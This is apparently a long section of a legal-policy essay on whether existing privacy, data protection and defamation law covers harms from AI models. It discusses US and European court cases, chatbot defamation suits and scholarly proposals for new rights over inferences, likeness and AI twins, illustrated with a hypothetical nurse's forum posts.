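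American courts did not follow, and probably could not have. They had no general data protection statute to interpret. Section 230 of a 1996 communications law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. Above all, the First Amendment protects the publication of lawfully obtained true facts. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled on that ground for a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, which the sheriff's department had released by mistake. A federal appeals court remarked in 2015, in *Garcia v. Google*, that the United States does not recognize a right to be forgotten.

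Another case from that year shows how much the two systems differ. Police in Connecticut had arrested Lorraine Martin on drug charges that prosecutors later dropped, and state law then treated the arrest as if it had never happened. She sued the news organizations that still had the story online. The court ruled against her because clearing her record did not make accurate reports of the arrest false.

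### Houses, cars and phones

American law went furthest in limiting surveillance by the government. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents on a public street had pointed a thermal imager at a house and found unusual heat, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a search, saying it wanted to preserve the degree of privacy against the government that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. The dissenters thought the agents had only drawn an inference from heat that was already outside the walls. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that the use of inference does not stop something from being a search, which is about as close as the Court has come to addressing attribute inference. But the ruling covered only devices that the general public does not use, so it may not apply to chatbots, which hundreds of millions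 of people use.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), agents had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks. The majority relied on the physical trespass, but five justices, in two separate opinions, thought that such long tracking invaded privacy even without a trespass. Justice Samuel Alito observed that following a car for weeks used to cost too much to do often, and that people had relied on this expense, which protected their privacy better than any statute.

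The argument about quantity, which lawyers call the mosaic or aggregation theory, came from the appeals court that had heard the same case in 2010. The judges wrote that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but that the same visit followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby-supply shop reveals much more. Anyone might have seen either trip, but almost nobody would have seen both. The German judges had already made the same point about census answers, and the European judges later made it about search results, though the three courts were interpreting very different legal texts.

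In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court adopted much of this reasoning. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from his wireless company without a warrant. The records placed him within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles about 101 times a day. Under older cases on bank records and dialled numbers, people lost constitutional protection for information they gave to a company. The Court refused to extend that rule to these records, because phones transmit their location without any real choice by their owners and are hard to live without. It did not decide whether police could obtain less than the seven days of records at issue without a warrant.

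The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to obtain anonymous location data from Google for every phone within 150 meters. They narrowed 19 users to nine and then to three, and obtained the names of those three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little, since a stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. Justice Elena Kagan answered that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic is private enough. She added that a search counts as one from the start, not only after it has gone too far. The majority worried that officials could pick any two hours they wanted from a store of everybody's movements.

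This makes the mosaic theory less necessary, at least for location. A court that protects two hours of data does not have to decide when a collection of harmless facts becomes a detailed picture of someone's life, a line that nobody had managed to draw. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the vote was six to three, that the lower court must still decide whether this warrant was valid, and that nobody knows what the ruling means for warrants asking who searched for a certain term. Google had meanwhile stopped keeping location histories on its own servers, which did more than the judgment to protect future users of that service.

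Kagan compared the location records to emails and calendars, which people regard as their own even though a company stores them. Dana could make a similar argument if the police asked a chatbot company for her saved conversations. That argument would do little to protect her forum posts, which anybody can read, and would not help her against a private insurer.

### Illinois acts early

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before most people had encountered biometric technology. Shops in the state had been testing payment by fingerprint, and the 2007 bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, the best-known company offering it, raised the question of who would buy the fingerprints. The Act requires a private company to get written consent before it collects a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry, and forbids the company to sell them. Legislators explained that a person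 can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. Victims can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

Almost nobody sued under Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act for its first seven years. Then lawyers noticed that Facebook was making face templates from users' photographs, and the resulting case settled for $650 million. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue without showing any injury beyond the violation itself. Four years later, in a case about the restaurant chain White Castle, whose staff scanned their fingers to see their pay stubs, it held that a company could owe damages for every scan. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery.

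Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act supports both sides of the argument about legislating early. Its drafters had shop tills in mind, but the law still worked against Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition tool from billions of photographs on the open web, because it regulated the biometric template rather than the device that collected it. It also created liability on a scale its drafters surely never intended, for practices such as clocking in by fingerprint that had done workers little visible harm.

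### Comparing the two periods

Courts extended old law when they had a broad text or principle to apply and a claimant who could point to a particular act, such as the advertisement in Pavesich, the bugged phone booth in Katz or the two search links in Costeja. Legislatures acted where judges had refused to, as in New York, or where the harm came from a general practice that no single lawsuit would have fixed, as with credit files. The German case falls between the two, because the judges named a new right but presented it as something the constitution had always contained. Warren and Brandeis had likewise presented their new right as already present in the English cases.

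Visibility only partly explains how quickly harms get a response. Credit files were as hidden as wiretaps, but Congress still acted on them. The response seems to have depended on someone exposing the practice, whether through a congressional hearing, a committee that heard 100 witnesses or news of a bankruptcy. The census was already visible because every household received the form. Researchers who test what AI models memorize and infer may now be exposing what the models do, as those hearings exposed earlier practices.

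Rights that sound equally important can differ greatly in how much people use them. Few IBM employees used their right to inspect their files, and the Illinois law went unused until law firms found it worthwhile to sue under it. Europeans have made well over a million delisting requests, for fairly clear reasons. People see the problem when they search for their own names, the web form is free, and Google can comply by removing a link. A right concerning AI models would probably be little used, like the IBM employees' right, unless it came with something like the notice given to rejected applicants, a cheap procedure or a fixed sum in damages.

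The precedents are less helpful for deciding whether a new right is needed. Nearly all the rights from this period assume that an organization holds an identifiable item, such as a file, a link or a face template, and can change it on request. That assumption fits the chatbot's saved notes and the pages its search tool fetches, but it fits the model's weights badly. The aggregation argument applies to inference, but in the United States it has succeeded mainly against the police. A history of new rights also leaves out the devices that alarmed people but turned out to need no new law, so it cannot show how often the alarm was justified.

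## The case that existing law is enough

Two groups think AI models require no new legal rights, but they agree on little else. Privacy campaigners believe that European data protection law already forbids much of what developers do, but that regulators have failed to enforce it. Trade associations and some American scholars believe that a model's weights contain nothing for privacy law to regulate, and that older law can address any harm a model's answers cause.

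### A law that names no technology

The GDPR's definition of personal data does not mention any machine or file format. Its preamble explains that companies could escape a law tied to one technique by switching to another. The European Court of Justice had already taken this approach when it applied a 1995 directive to Google's search engine without requiring an amendment.

Privacy International, a campaign group, applied the same reasoning to chatbots in August 2024. The GDPR requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, and developers did not ask for consent from the people whose posts they copied. *Large language models and data protection*, the group's paper, says the only ground that could apply is "legitimate interest". The developer must need the data for a legitimate purpose, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that purpose. Privacy International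 doubts that indiscriminate copying of the web can pass this test, partly because almost nobody before 2022 would have expected it. Dana wrote her forum posts for other patients, and on this view a developer broke the law when it copied them for training, whether or not a model ever repeats them. The Austrian group noyb made a similar argument in its 2024 complaint about OpenAI, saying that the technology has to follow the law and not the other way round.

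Under this argument, Dana already has rights today. It also raises a fair concern about creating new ones, because the same regulators would probably have to enforce them. If those regulators lack the staff or the will to apply the GDPR, they would enforce new rights no better.

But Privacy International also explains that companies struggle to honour people's rights because of how the models work. The problem is therefore more than a failure of enforcement. If nobody can cleanly remove Dana's number from the weights, a regulator who insists on removal is in effect telling the company to retrain the model or withdraw it. Italy's regulator briefly went nearly that far in 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. Campaigners may think withdrawal is the right penalty, but many people who support the GDPR would not.

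### Nothing to regulate until the model answers

The fullest argument that existing law is enough is *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a 2026 brief by Kristian Stout for the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research centre generally wary of regulation. The brief counts training text as memorized only when a model outputs it word for word or nearly so. Cooper and Grimmelmann's wider definition also includes text that nobody has yet extracted from the model. Under the narrower definition, personal information that is stored in the weights but has never been output is not memorized, so the law has nothing to apply to until the model outputs it.

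ICLE argues that models seldom reproduce their training data. When testers give recent large models the beginning of a training passage, the models complete it verbatim about 1 to 4 per cent of the time. The brief also cites a 2021 experiment on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and puts the rate there at about 0.1 per cent. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 texts in that experiment and confirmed 604 copies of training data. The 0.1 per cent figure is misleading because the researchers checked only 1,800 of the texts, the ones they thought most likely to be copies, so nobody knows how many more copies the other 598,200 contained.

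ICLE is more convincing about who is at risk. Since models mostly reproduce much-repeated text, public figures, academics and journalists are more exposed than a nurse whose name appears in one newsletter. But the brief also lists phone numbers and "Contact me at" lines among the easiest text to extract, on the ground that they are predictable. The wording around Dana's number is predictable, but the digits are not.

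The brief then goes through American statutes to show that liability begins when somebody discloses or misuses information. HIPAA, the health privacy law, applies to hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to credit bureaus and people who use their reports, and other statutes cover banks, children's websites and video services. The Federal Trade Commission has broader authority over unfair practices, but only when they cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. California's privacy statute goes further and requires businesses to collect and keep no more personal information than they reasonably need, and its regulator requires some of them to assess their risks. ICLE maintains that even this law regulates what a business does with information and does not treat model weights themselves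 as personal information.

This is largely right as a description of American law, but little of that law would help Dana. HIPAA applies if her hospital's own chatbot reveals her illness, but probably none of those statutes applies if a general-purpose chatbot does, because its developer is not a hospital, a bank or a video service. Her best chance may be the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which ICLE accepts could cover a company whose system assembles facts about people and supplies them for insurance decisions. She might also sue for publicizing private facts, but courts usually require that the defendant told the public at large, and a chatbot answers one person at a time.

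Two German trade associations made a similar case in August 2025, when the federal data protection commissioner asked how the GDPR should apply to AI models. Bitkom (2025) compared a model to a pocket calculator, which applies internal rules to whatever the user enters. It argued that a model's calculation does not process personal data if the answer contains none, and that a broader reading would bring even spelling correction under the GDPR. The comparison is weak because ChatGPT can supply the home address of Singapore's first prime minister, which a calculator cannot do. Bitkom argued more persuasively that, to find out how much a model holds about each person, a developer would have to index its training data by person, which would intrude on people more than the training did.

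Both associations would let people exercise their rights over the training data and the answers, but not over the weights. A company would leave a person's details out of the next training run and meanwhile filter them from the answers. In support, BVDW's *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) cites the European rulings that made Google remove links. Those rulings support filtering answers better than they support exempting the weights, because the same court counted Google's internal collecting and storing of data as processing. European regulators disagree about whether weights contain personal data. Hamburg's regulator holds that they don't, while the European Data Protection Board wants this decided model by model.

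The campaigners therefore think Dana can object to the training itself, while the trade associations think she has to wait until a model outputs her number.

### The law of the horse

The general argument against writing law for particular technologies predates chatbots. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that it was not much of a subject. His talk, *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, took its title from a remark by a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, who was proud that the school taught no course on the law of the horse. Many lawsuits involve horses, such as those brought by buyers of lame horses or by people who have been kicked. A student who collected these cases would miss the general rules of contract and injury that decide them, and Easterbrook thought a student of computer law would make the same mistake.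 He also distrusted legislators' ability to predict, saying that mistakes in legislation are common and "never more so than when the technology is galloping forward".

Easterbrook wanted clear rules, and he wanted lawmakers to create property rights where none existed so that people could bargain over them. His argument therefore weighs against a right that covers only AI, but not against every new right over personal information.

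Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in 1999 in an article also called *The Law of the Horse*. He argued that behaviour is controlled by law, social norms, prices and what he called architecture, the way a place or a piece of software is built. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but a website of the 1990s could not. A shop would need a member of staff to follow a customer and note every item she looked at, and she would notice. A website can do this without extra staff and without her noticing. The legal rule may be the same in both places, but it protects her much less online because it relied on a practical obstacle that is no longer there. For privacy, Lessig proposed combining a property right in personal data with software that would negotiate over it on the user's behalf.

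Dana's forum posts are a good example of Lessig's argument. She was protected by how much work it took to link them to her name, so her practical position has changed since she wrote them, though her legal position has not. Lessig's argument shows that the protection a rule gives can change even when the rule does not, but it does not show that Dana needs a new right. Whether the general rules still work is a factual question, and the best place to look for an answer is defamation, an old and general body of law that Americans have been using against AI companies since 2023.

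### Defamation suits over what chatbots said

A person who sues for defamation in the United States has to show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, and was at fault. A private person normally has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, explains why Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for text that its own model composed.

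In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) reports her holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings, could not have taken the summary for fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that she treated Walters as a public figure and found no negligence, no actual malice, and no proof of harm that would entitle him to damages.

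Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reported that Walters's lawyers had argued OpenAI was running "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who excuses every slander by adding that it may not be true. The complaint is reasonable, but this was a poor case for it because the only recipient was a journalist who had been warned. On negligence, OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, had argued that the company leads the industry in reducing false answers. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, called the suit bogus but noted that comparisons with industry standards raise expensive questions of fact, starting with how to define the industry. Such standards are also easy to meet if every company's model invents claims about people.

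Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger claim. It sued Google in March 2025 because AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, had falsely told people that the state's attorney general had sued the company over its sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that salespeople noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 and that former customers said they had cancelled because of what they found on Google. One lost contract was worth $150,000, and the company puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. The company is probably not a public figure, so it would need to prove only negligence.

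A year and a half later, published reports mention no court ruling on fault. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had tried to move it too late, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued both Meta and Google over false statements by their chatbots. He sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had placed him at the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, and he settled within months. His suit against Google is ongoing. In December 2023 he complained on X that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee wrote to him that day, but told him two months later that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent two more notices in the summer of 2025, which reached the legal department.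 He is suing over 22 statements from the following weeks, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She distinguished it from Walters's case because his had failed only after both sides had gathered evidence, and because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the answer would probably be false. Starbuck says he told Google beforehand. She also declined to consider Google's disclaimers, because nothing before her showed their wording or who had seen them.

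The ruling supports Starbuck less than it may seem to. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible, and Google had agreed to assume for now that AI output can be defamatory. Two of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot, which told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had designed it to be biased. The chatbot could easily have invented both claims too. Adams let them stand because she could not rule them out without evidence.

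A similar suit is under way in Chicago. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, says AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a federal judge let part of the case proceed in September, and Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. He says that he received a private apology after complaining in May 2025, but that the summaries still described him as a drug "kingpin" sixteen months later.

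These cases show why fault is hard to prove against the maker of a model. American courts look for fault in a person. In a suit against a newspaper, that person is the reporter or the editor who approved the story. A chatbot composes its answer when somebody asks, and no employee reads it first, so nobody at the company knows of a false statement until someone complains. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) likewise says of Starbuck's complaint that liability depends on what Google knew, not on what its AI did. Plaintiffs have responded by sending notices and suing over whatever the model produces afterwards. If those suits succeed, Americans will in practice have a right to have false statements corrected on request. But only people who discover the statement and can afford to sue will be able to use that right. Starbuck, who has a large following online, got an answer from a Google employee in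 a day, and Dana probably would not. But she would be a private figure, so a company that had ignored a known problem could be liable to her for negligence even if she had never written to it.

Germany shows that the difficulty comes from American law, not the technology. A German claimant who wants only an order to stop a false statement generally does not have to prove fault. In 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop publishing AI summaries that had falsely tied companies to a fraud scheme. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, and that Google planned to appeal. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. Neither court needed a new statute, which is good evidence that existing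 law can handle invented claims.

Truth defeats a defamation claim, so defamation law is not evidence that existing law covers true statements. It might help Dana if a chatbot falsely accused her of theft, but not if the chatbot gave out her real number or correctly guessed her illness.

### The free speech objection

The rule that public figures must prove actual malice comes from the First Amendment, and some scholars think the same amendment rules out most new rights over true information. Volokh's *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy* (2000) argues that a right to control information about yourself is a right to have the government stop other people from speaking about you. Volokh accepted the enforcement of confidentiality promises but objected to a general rule binding people who had promised nothing. He worried that courts that accepted such a rule for privacy would find it hard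 to refuse other restrictions on speech.

The Supreme Court came close to this position in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies were selling data companies records of what each doctor prescribed. The companies removed the patients' names, analysed the records and sold the results to drug manufacturers, whose sales staff used them to tailor their pitches. A Vermont statute barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and manufacturers from using them in marketing, unless the doctor agreed, but university researchers could still have them. The Court struck the statute down 6–3. In an earlier case, a lower court had treated such data as a product like beef jerky, but Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that there was a strong argument for treating it as speech. He did not have to decide, because the law singled out one kind of speaker and one kind of message and would have failed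 either way.

Many privacy lawyers reply that processing data is conduct rather than speech. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *Sorrell* treated Vermont's law as ordinary regulation of business, and Neil Richards, the historian of the privacy torts, has since argued that most data protection rules are constitutional for a similar reason. On this view, a credit bureau that calculates a score is not taking part in public debate. The argument has had some success in court. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI under the Illinois biometric law, a state judge held in 2021 that making a template from a face was partly speech and partly conduct, and let the case proceed. Bambauer argues instead that creating and using data deserve protection as speech because people learn things that way.

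The First Amendment objection is probably stronger against laws that regulate a model's outputs than against laws that regulate its training. A rule that a chatbot may not tell a user what illness a particular person has looks much more like a restriction on speech than a rule about copying forum posts for training, which looks like regulation of conduct. However, in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The stronger objection to output rules is awkward for the industry's version of the case against new rights, because ICLE wants the law to concentrate on outputs.

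In *Sorrell*, Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had restricted disclosure of the records generally, with a few narrow exceptions. A statute that barred only AI companies from inferring illnesses would face the same difficulty as Vermont's, but a privacy law that covered everyone might survive. That supports Easterbrook's preference for general rules, but it is also a reason for Congress to pass a general privacy law, which the United States does not have.

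### What each camp has to prove

The campaigners' version of this argument is right only if regulators can make developers comply with the GDPR as it stands. Either developers must be able to find, correct and erase what their models hold about a person, or regulators must be prepared to take models off the market when developers can't. Otherwise, people have rights that nobody can put into practice.

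The industry's version of this argument depends more on facts about models. Its supporters have to show that models seldom reveal private people's details, and that filters catch those details when they do. They also need an existing legal claim that a person could win over a chatbot's true statement, because the defamation suits have tested only false ones. The person also has to find out what was said or guessed about them. Keene and Starbuck could do that by typing in their own names, but an insurer's guesses would stay hidden from Dana.

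## The case for new individual rights

Suppose a life insurer uses a model to identify Dana behind her pseudonym on a health forum, concludes that she probably has multiple sclerosis, and raises her premium. Her right to see her credit bureau file wouldn't help, because the insurer bought no report, and neither would her right to sue someone who publicizes a private fact, because the insurer has told nobody. Under the GDPR she could ask what the insurer holds about her, but European courts have been cautious about letting people challenge the conclusions that others draw from their data.

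People who want new rights argue that existing rights cover records somebody collected or facts somebody disclosed, and that a model can harm a person without either. Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that Europeans have control over how organizations collect and process their data, but very little over how organizations evaluate it. Pistilli and Trevelin likewise argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) that a person can consent to a developer training a model on her data, but cannot meaningfully consent to everything the model may later produce from it.

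The argument for new rights is stronger for inference and imitation than for memorization. A developer copied a newsletter containing Dana's mobile number, and a chatbot that gives out the number is disclosing it. Her main difficulty in this case is getting the number out of the model's weights, and most of the proposed rights would not help with that.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute propose a new right for anyone about whom a data controller draws a "high-risk" inference through large-scale data analysis. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages a reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is a hard-to-verify prediction or opinion used for an important decision. Their example of an unverifiable inference is that a borrower will default on a loan within five years. The GDPR already has a rule on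 important decisions made by software alone, but this right would also apply when a human makes the final decision.

The controller would have to justify the practice before using it at scale. Dana's insurer would have to explain why a patients' forum is an acceptable source for judging customers, and why a guess about illness is a relevant and acceptable basis for a premium. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate. Afterwards Dana could contest the result and supply further information. If the insurer had made a checkable mistake, such as wrongly recording that she owned a house, it would presumably correct it. But Wachter and Mittelstadt would leave the decision with the company, so she would have no guarantee that a prediction would change. A company could still experiment before deployment without justifying itself, and the right would have to be balanced against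 trade secrets, intellectual property and freedom of expression.

Dana would gain most from the advance notice, because she could learn that the insurer reads patient forums before it reads hers, even if no one had bought a credit report.

The weak point of Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences is the word "reasonable". They criticize the GDPR's existing right to contest automated decisions because an objection succeeds only if the decision broke some standard, and data protection law supplies few standards for decisions. Their own proposal is open to a milder form of this criticism, because statisticians can measure how reliable an inference is, but nobody can measure whether its source is acceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest weighing the damage against the expected benefit, and they do not want to leave that judgment to the company alone.

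The tests also protect Dana less when the insurer guesses correctly. An insurer that often guesses wrong fails the reliability test, but one that guesses right passes it, and an illness is plainly relevant to the price of life insurance. Her protection against a correct guess therefore depends on the acceptability test, which is the hardest to define.

German law offers a precedent for a more concrete approach. From 2010 it required credit scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data, and forbade them to base a score on a person's address alone. The statute is no longer in force, but it shows that a legislature can define a reasonable inference for one industry. A rule against using data from patient forums to set insurance premiums would be just as easy to write, and Dana would not have to wait for courts to decide what "acceptable" means.

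Applying the right to a general-purpose chatbot would be harder. An insurer can justify an inference in advance because it knows what it intends to infer, but a chatbot company doesn't know when a neighbour will paste in Dana's posts and ask what is wrong with her. The company could refuse to answer health questions about identifiable people, but it could hardly justify in advance every inference that a user might request.

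### Whether an inference can violate privacy at all

Some philosophers doubt that drawing an inference wrongs anybody. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues that people who obtain information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, so he infers that Smith's kidneys are failing. Smith doesn't know about this link and would rather Tom didn't find out, but Mainz thinks Tom does not wrong him. Mainz also sees no violation when Jones boasts to his neighbour about his pickup truck and a model that the neighbour trained on public data predicts that Jones votes Republican.

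Dana's case is very close to Smith's. Dana disclosed her numb fingers, her infusions and her trouble with heat, and the remaining information is in a medical textbook.

Mainz offers two main reasons to think that inferring something about a person from properly obtained information does not violate their rights. The first is borrowed from Robert Nozick, who argued that a distribution of wealth is just if it came about by just steps from a just starting point. Likewise, if someone obtained every premise properly and reasoned correctly, it is hard to say which step was wrong. The second is that merely knowing something about a person does not seem to be the kind of thing that can violate a right.

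Mainz is arguing against Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson, who think people give up their privacy only over what they intend to make public. They imagine Annabel, an actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it reveals a rare disorder. A researcher named Brian works out that she has it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson say Brian violates her right to privacy. They accept that, on their view, Sherlock Holmes would also infringe it if he met her at a party and deduced the disorder from her stories. Mainz finds this implausible, and adds that on their view Jones's neighbour, if he already knew the statistics on trucks, would have to put his fingers in his ears whenever Jones talked about his truck.

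Mainz is probably right that a deduction alone violates no right. But Brian also went to the newspapers, and that may be why his conduct seems wrong. Mainz accepts that a company may act wrongly in how it uses an inference. His argument therefore doesn't fully support his advice that lawmakers should probably not extend privacy and data protection law to inferences from legitimately obtained information. An insurer that raises Dana's premium because of an inference has done more than make a deduction, and Wachter and Mittelstadt would leave it free to draw such inferences until it wanted to use them at scale.

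Mainz's principle protects only inferences from legitimately obtained information, and he concedes that companies may have obtained much of theirs improperly. If campaigners are right that developers broke European law when they copied the web, the principle does not protect inferences from that data.

Mainz also holds that, in principle, it doesn't matter how many people a company draws inferences about or how accurate the inferences are. This is nearly the opposite of the mosaic theory that American judges have applied to location tracking. Mainz responds to the complaint that people never agreed to the inferences by saying that many people now know companies draw them from what they share online. This reply is fair for a post Dana wrote this year, but much less so for one she wrote before chatbots existed.

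### Personal data as likeness

Takhshid (2024), in *Data as Likeness*, argues that personal data are now as much a part of someone's identity as a face or a voice, and that American courts should treat them as likeness under the tort of appropriation. This approach would rely on judges rather than a legislature. The tort began with names and pictures, and courts have since extended it. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over an advertisement in which one of her former backup singers imitated her voice. Four years later the same court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over a robot that resembled her.

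Under her proposal, anyone whom the data identify, or could identify with moderate probability, could sue whoever used the data for their own benefit without consent. The plaintiff would not have to prove financial loss, distress or publication. This matters because in 2021 the US Supreme Court barred people from suing a credit bureau in federal court over errors in files that it had not sent to anyone. The Court asked whether their injury resembled one that courts had traditionally recognized, and courts have recognized appropriation as a wrong for more than a century. Defendants could still rely on consent and on free-speech defences such as newsworthiness, public interest and parody.

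Two of the cases she discusses would help Dana. In 1984 New York's highest court let a mother and daughter sue over an advertisement that showed them only from behind, because the woman's husband had recognized them. Dana's pseudonym might likewise not defeat her claim if her posts describe her well enough to identify her. In 2016 a federal judge let a man sue the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal for reusing a selfie he had posted publicly on Instagram, so posting something publicly does not always forfeit a claim over its reuse. Dana has also never accepted the developer's terms of use, although the forum's terms might give the forum a licence to pass her posts on.

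If courts accepted the theory, Dana could sue over the training itself, including the copying of her phone number, without waiting for a chatbot to reveal the number. She could also sue the insurer.

The theory is weaker against a developer than against the insurer. Under the Restatement, an incidental mention of someone is not appropriation; the defendant must take advantage of the person's reputation or some other value in their identity. The milling company wanted Abigail Roberson's face, and the insurer wants to know about Dana in particular, but another nurse's posts would serve a developer just as well. Takhshid answers that people remain identifiable in very large collections of data, and that companies can build those collections only from individuals' data. This shows that Dana is in the collection, but not that the developer profits from her identity.

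The free-speech defence is also a problem for Takhshid's tort. She accepts a distinction that the law professors Robert Post and Jennifer Rothman draw between data a company holds privately, which the law may regulate, and public discussion of information that is already public. This distinction helps her tort survive the Supreme Court's ruling on prescription records, but it might also protect a chatbot that repeats Dana's posts and the newsletter, because both are on the public web.

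### Owning an AI twin

Jurcys, Greenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns My AI Twin?*, argue that the law should treat people as the owners of AI models that represent them, or "AI twins". Most legal scholars have rejected the idea that people own their data, partly because they consider "data" too vague to own. Jurcys and colleagues reply that property traditionally requires a clearly defined asset, exclusive control and value to the owner, and that data can meet these conditions if a person gathers it in a private, password-protected store. In their view, an AI twin that runs on that store would belong to the same person.

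The right would mainly bind the company that hosts the twin. The company could not cut off the owner's access or stop the owner from moving the twin to another service. Online game players have no such protection, because they usually hold only a licence to use their characters.

The proposed ownership would help Dana if she built a twin to answer junior nurses' questions and the company hosting it closed her account. It would not help her against a clone that a former partner made from her emails, because it covers only the data in her own store, not copies held elsewhere. It might even favour the former partner, who has a clearly defined folder of emails, sole control of it and a reason to value it. *Who are you?* warns that private conversations contain other people's secrets, such as a relative's address or a friend's sexual history. It recommends that messaging services notify the other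 party before an AI assistant reads a shared conversation, and let them refuse. That would help Dana more than ownership would, unless the former partner had already saved the emails.

The argument for ownership is also partly circular. Exclusive control is one of the conditions for owning a twin, but Jurcys and colleagues acknowledge that the host stays involved in running it and could disconnect its owner. They want the law to prevent this, so the law would first have to give the owner the control that justifies ownership.

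Rothman objects that people can lose what they own. In *The Right of Publicity* (2018), she criticizes the rule, dating from a 1953 baseball-card dispute, that people can transfer the right to their own name and likeness. An unknown singer might sign it over in a first contract, or creditors might claim it. In 2006 Ron Goldman's family asked a California judge to give them O. J. Simpson's right of publicity because Simpson had not paid the damages he owed after a civil jury held him liable for Goldman's death. The judge refused, but making the right transferable encourages such requests.

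The danger is greater with a twin than with a photograph, because whoever acquires a twin can make it say new things. A hospital might require nurses to sign over twins trained on their messages, and could keep using Dana's after she left. Rothman would let people license particular uses of their identity without selling the right itself, and the same limit would suit AI twins. Licences would also need limits on their duration and scope, since a permanent licence for every purpose is effectively a sale.

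### A right not to be simulated

*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) calls ownership "the wrong frame" for models that represent how a particular person thinks. Its example is Diego, a patient at a mental health clinic that builds a model of him from therapy transcripts, sleep data and phone use. The clinic uses the model to test how he would react if his family became involved in his treatment. Diego thinks this would harm him, but the model predicts otherwise. Rules on automated decisions do not apply because the clinic has not yet made a decision about him, even though his therapist may already trust the model over Diego.

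Under Bonagiri and colleagues' proposal, Diego could find out whether the clinic runs such simulations, what data it uses and who sees the results. He could have the model corrected or retired, and the clinic could not pass it to an insurer without a new justification, an independent review and his renewed consent. These rights would apply whenever somebody makes claims about how a specific person thinks and then acts on those claims, even if the model describes "patients like Diego" rather than Diego himself. They would not normally cover a film recommender that infers taste.

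New rights would protect Dana if her insurer simulated how she would respond to a higher premium before offering one. But the right to correct a model would be of limited use, because she could improve a poor copy of herself only by supplying more information. She would probably prefer to have the copy deleted.

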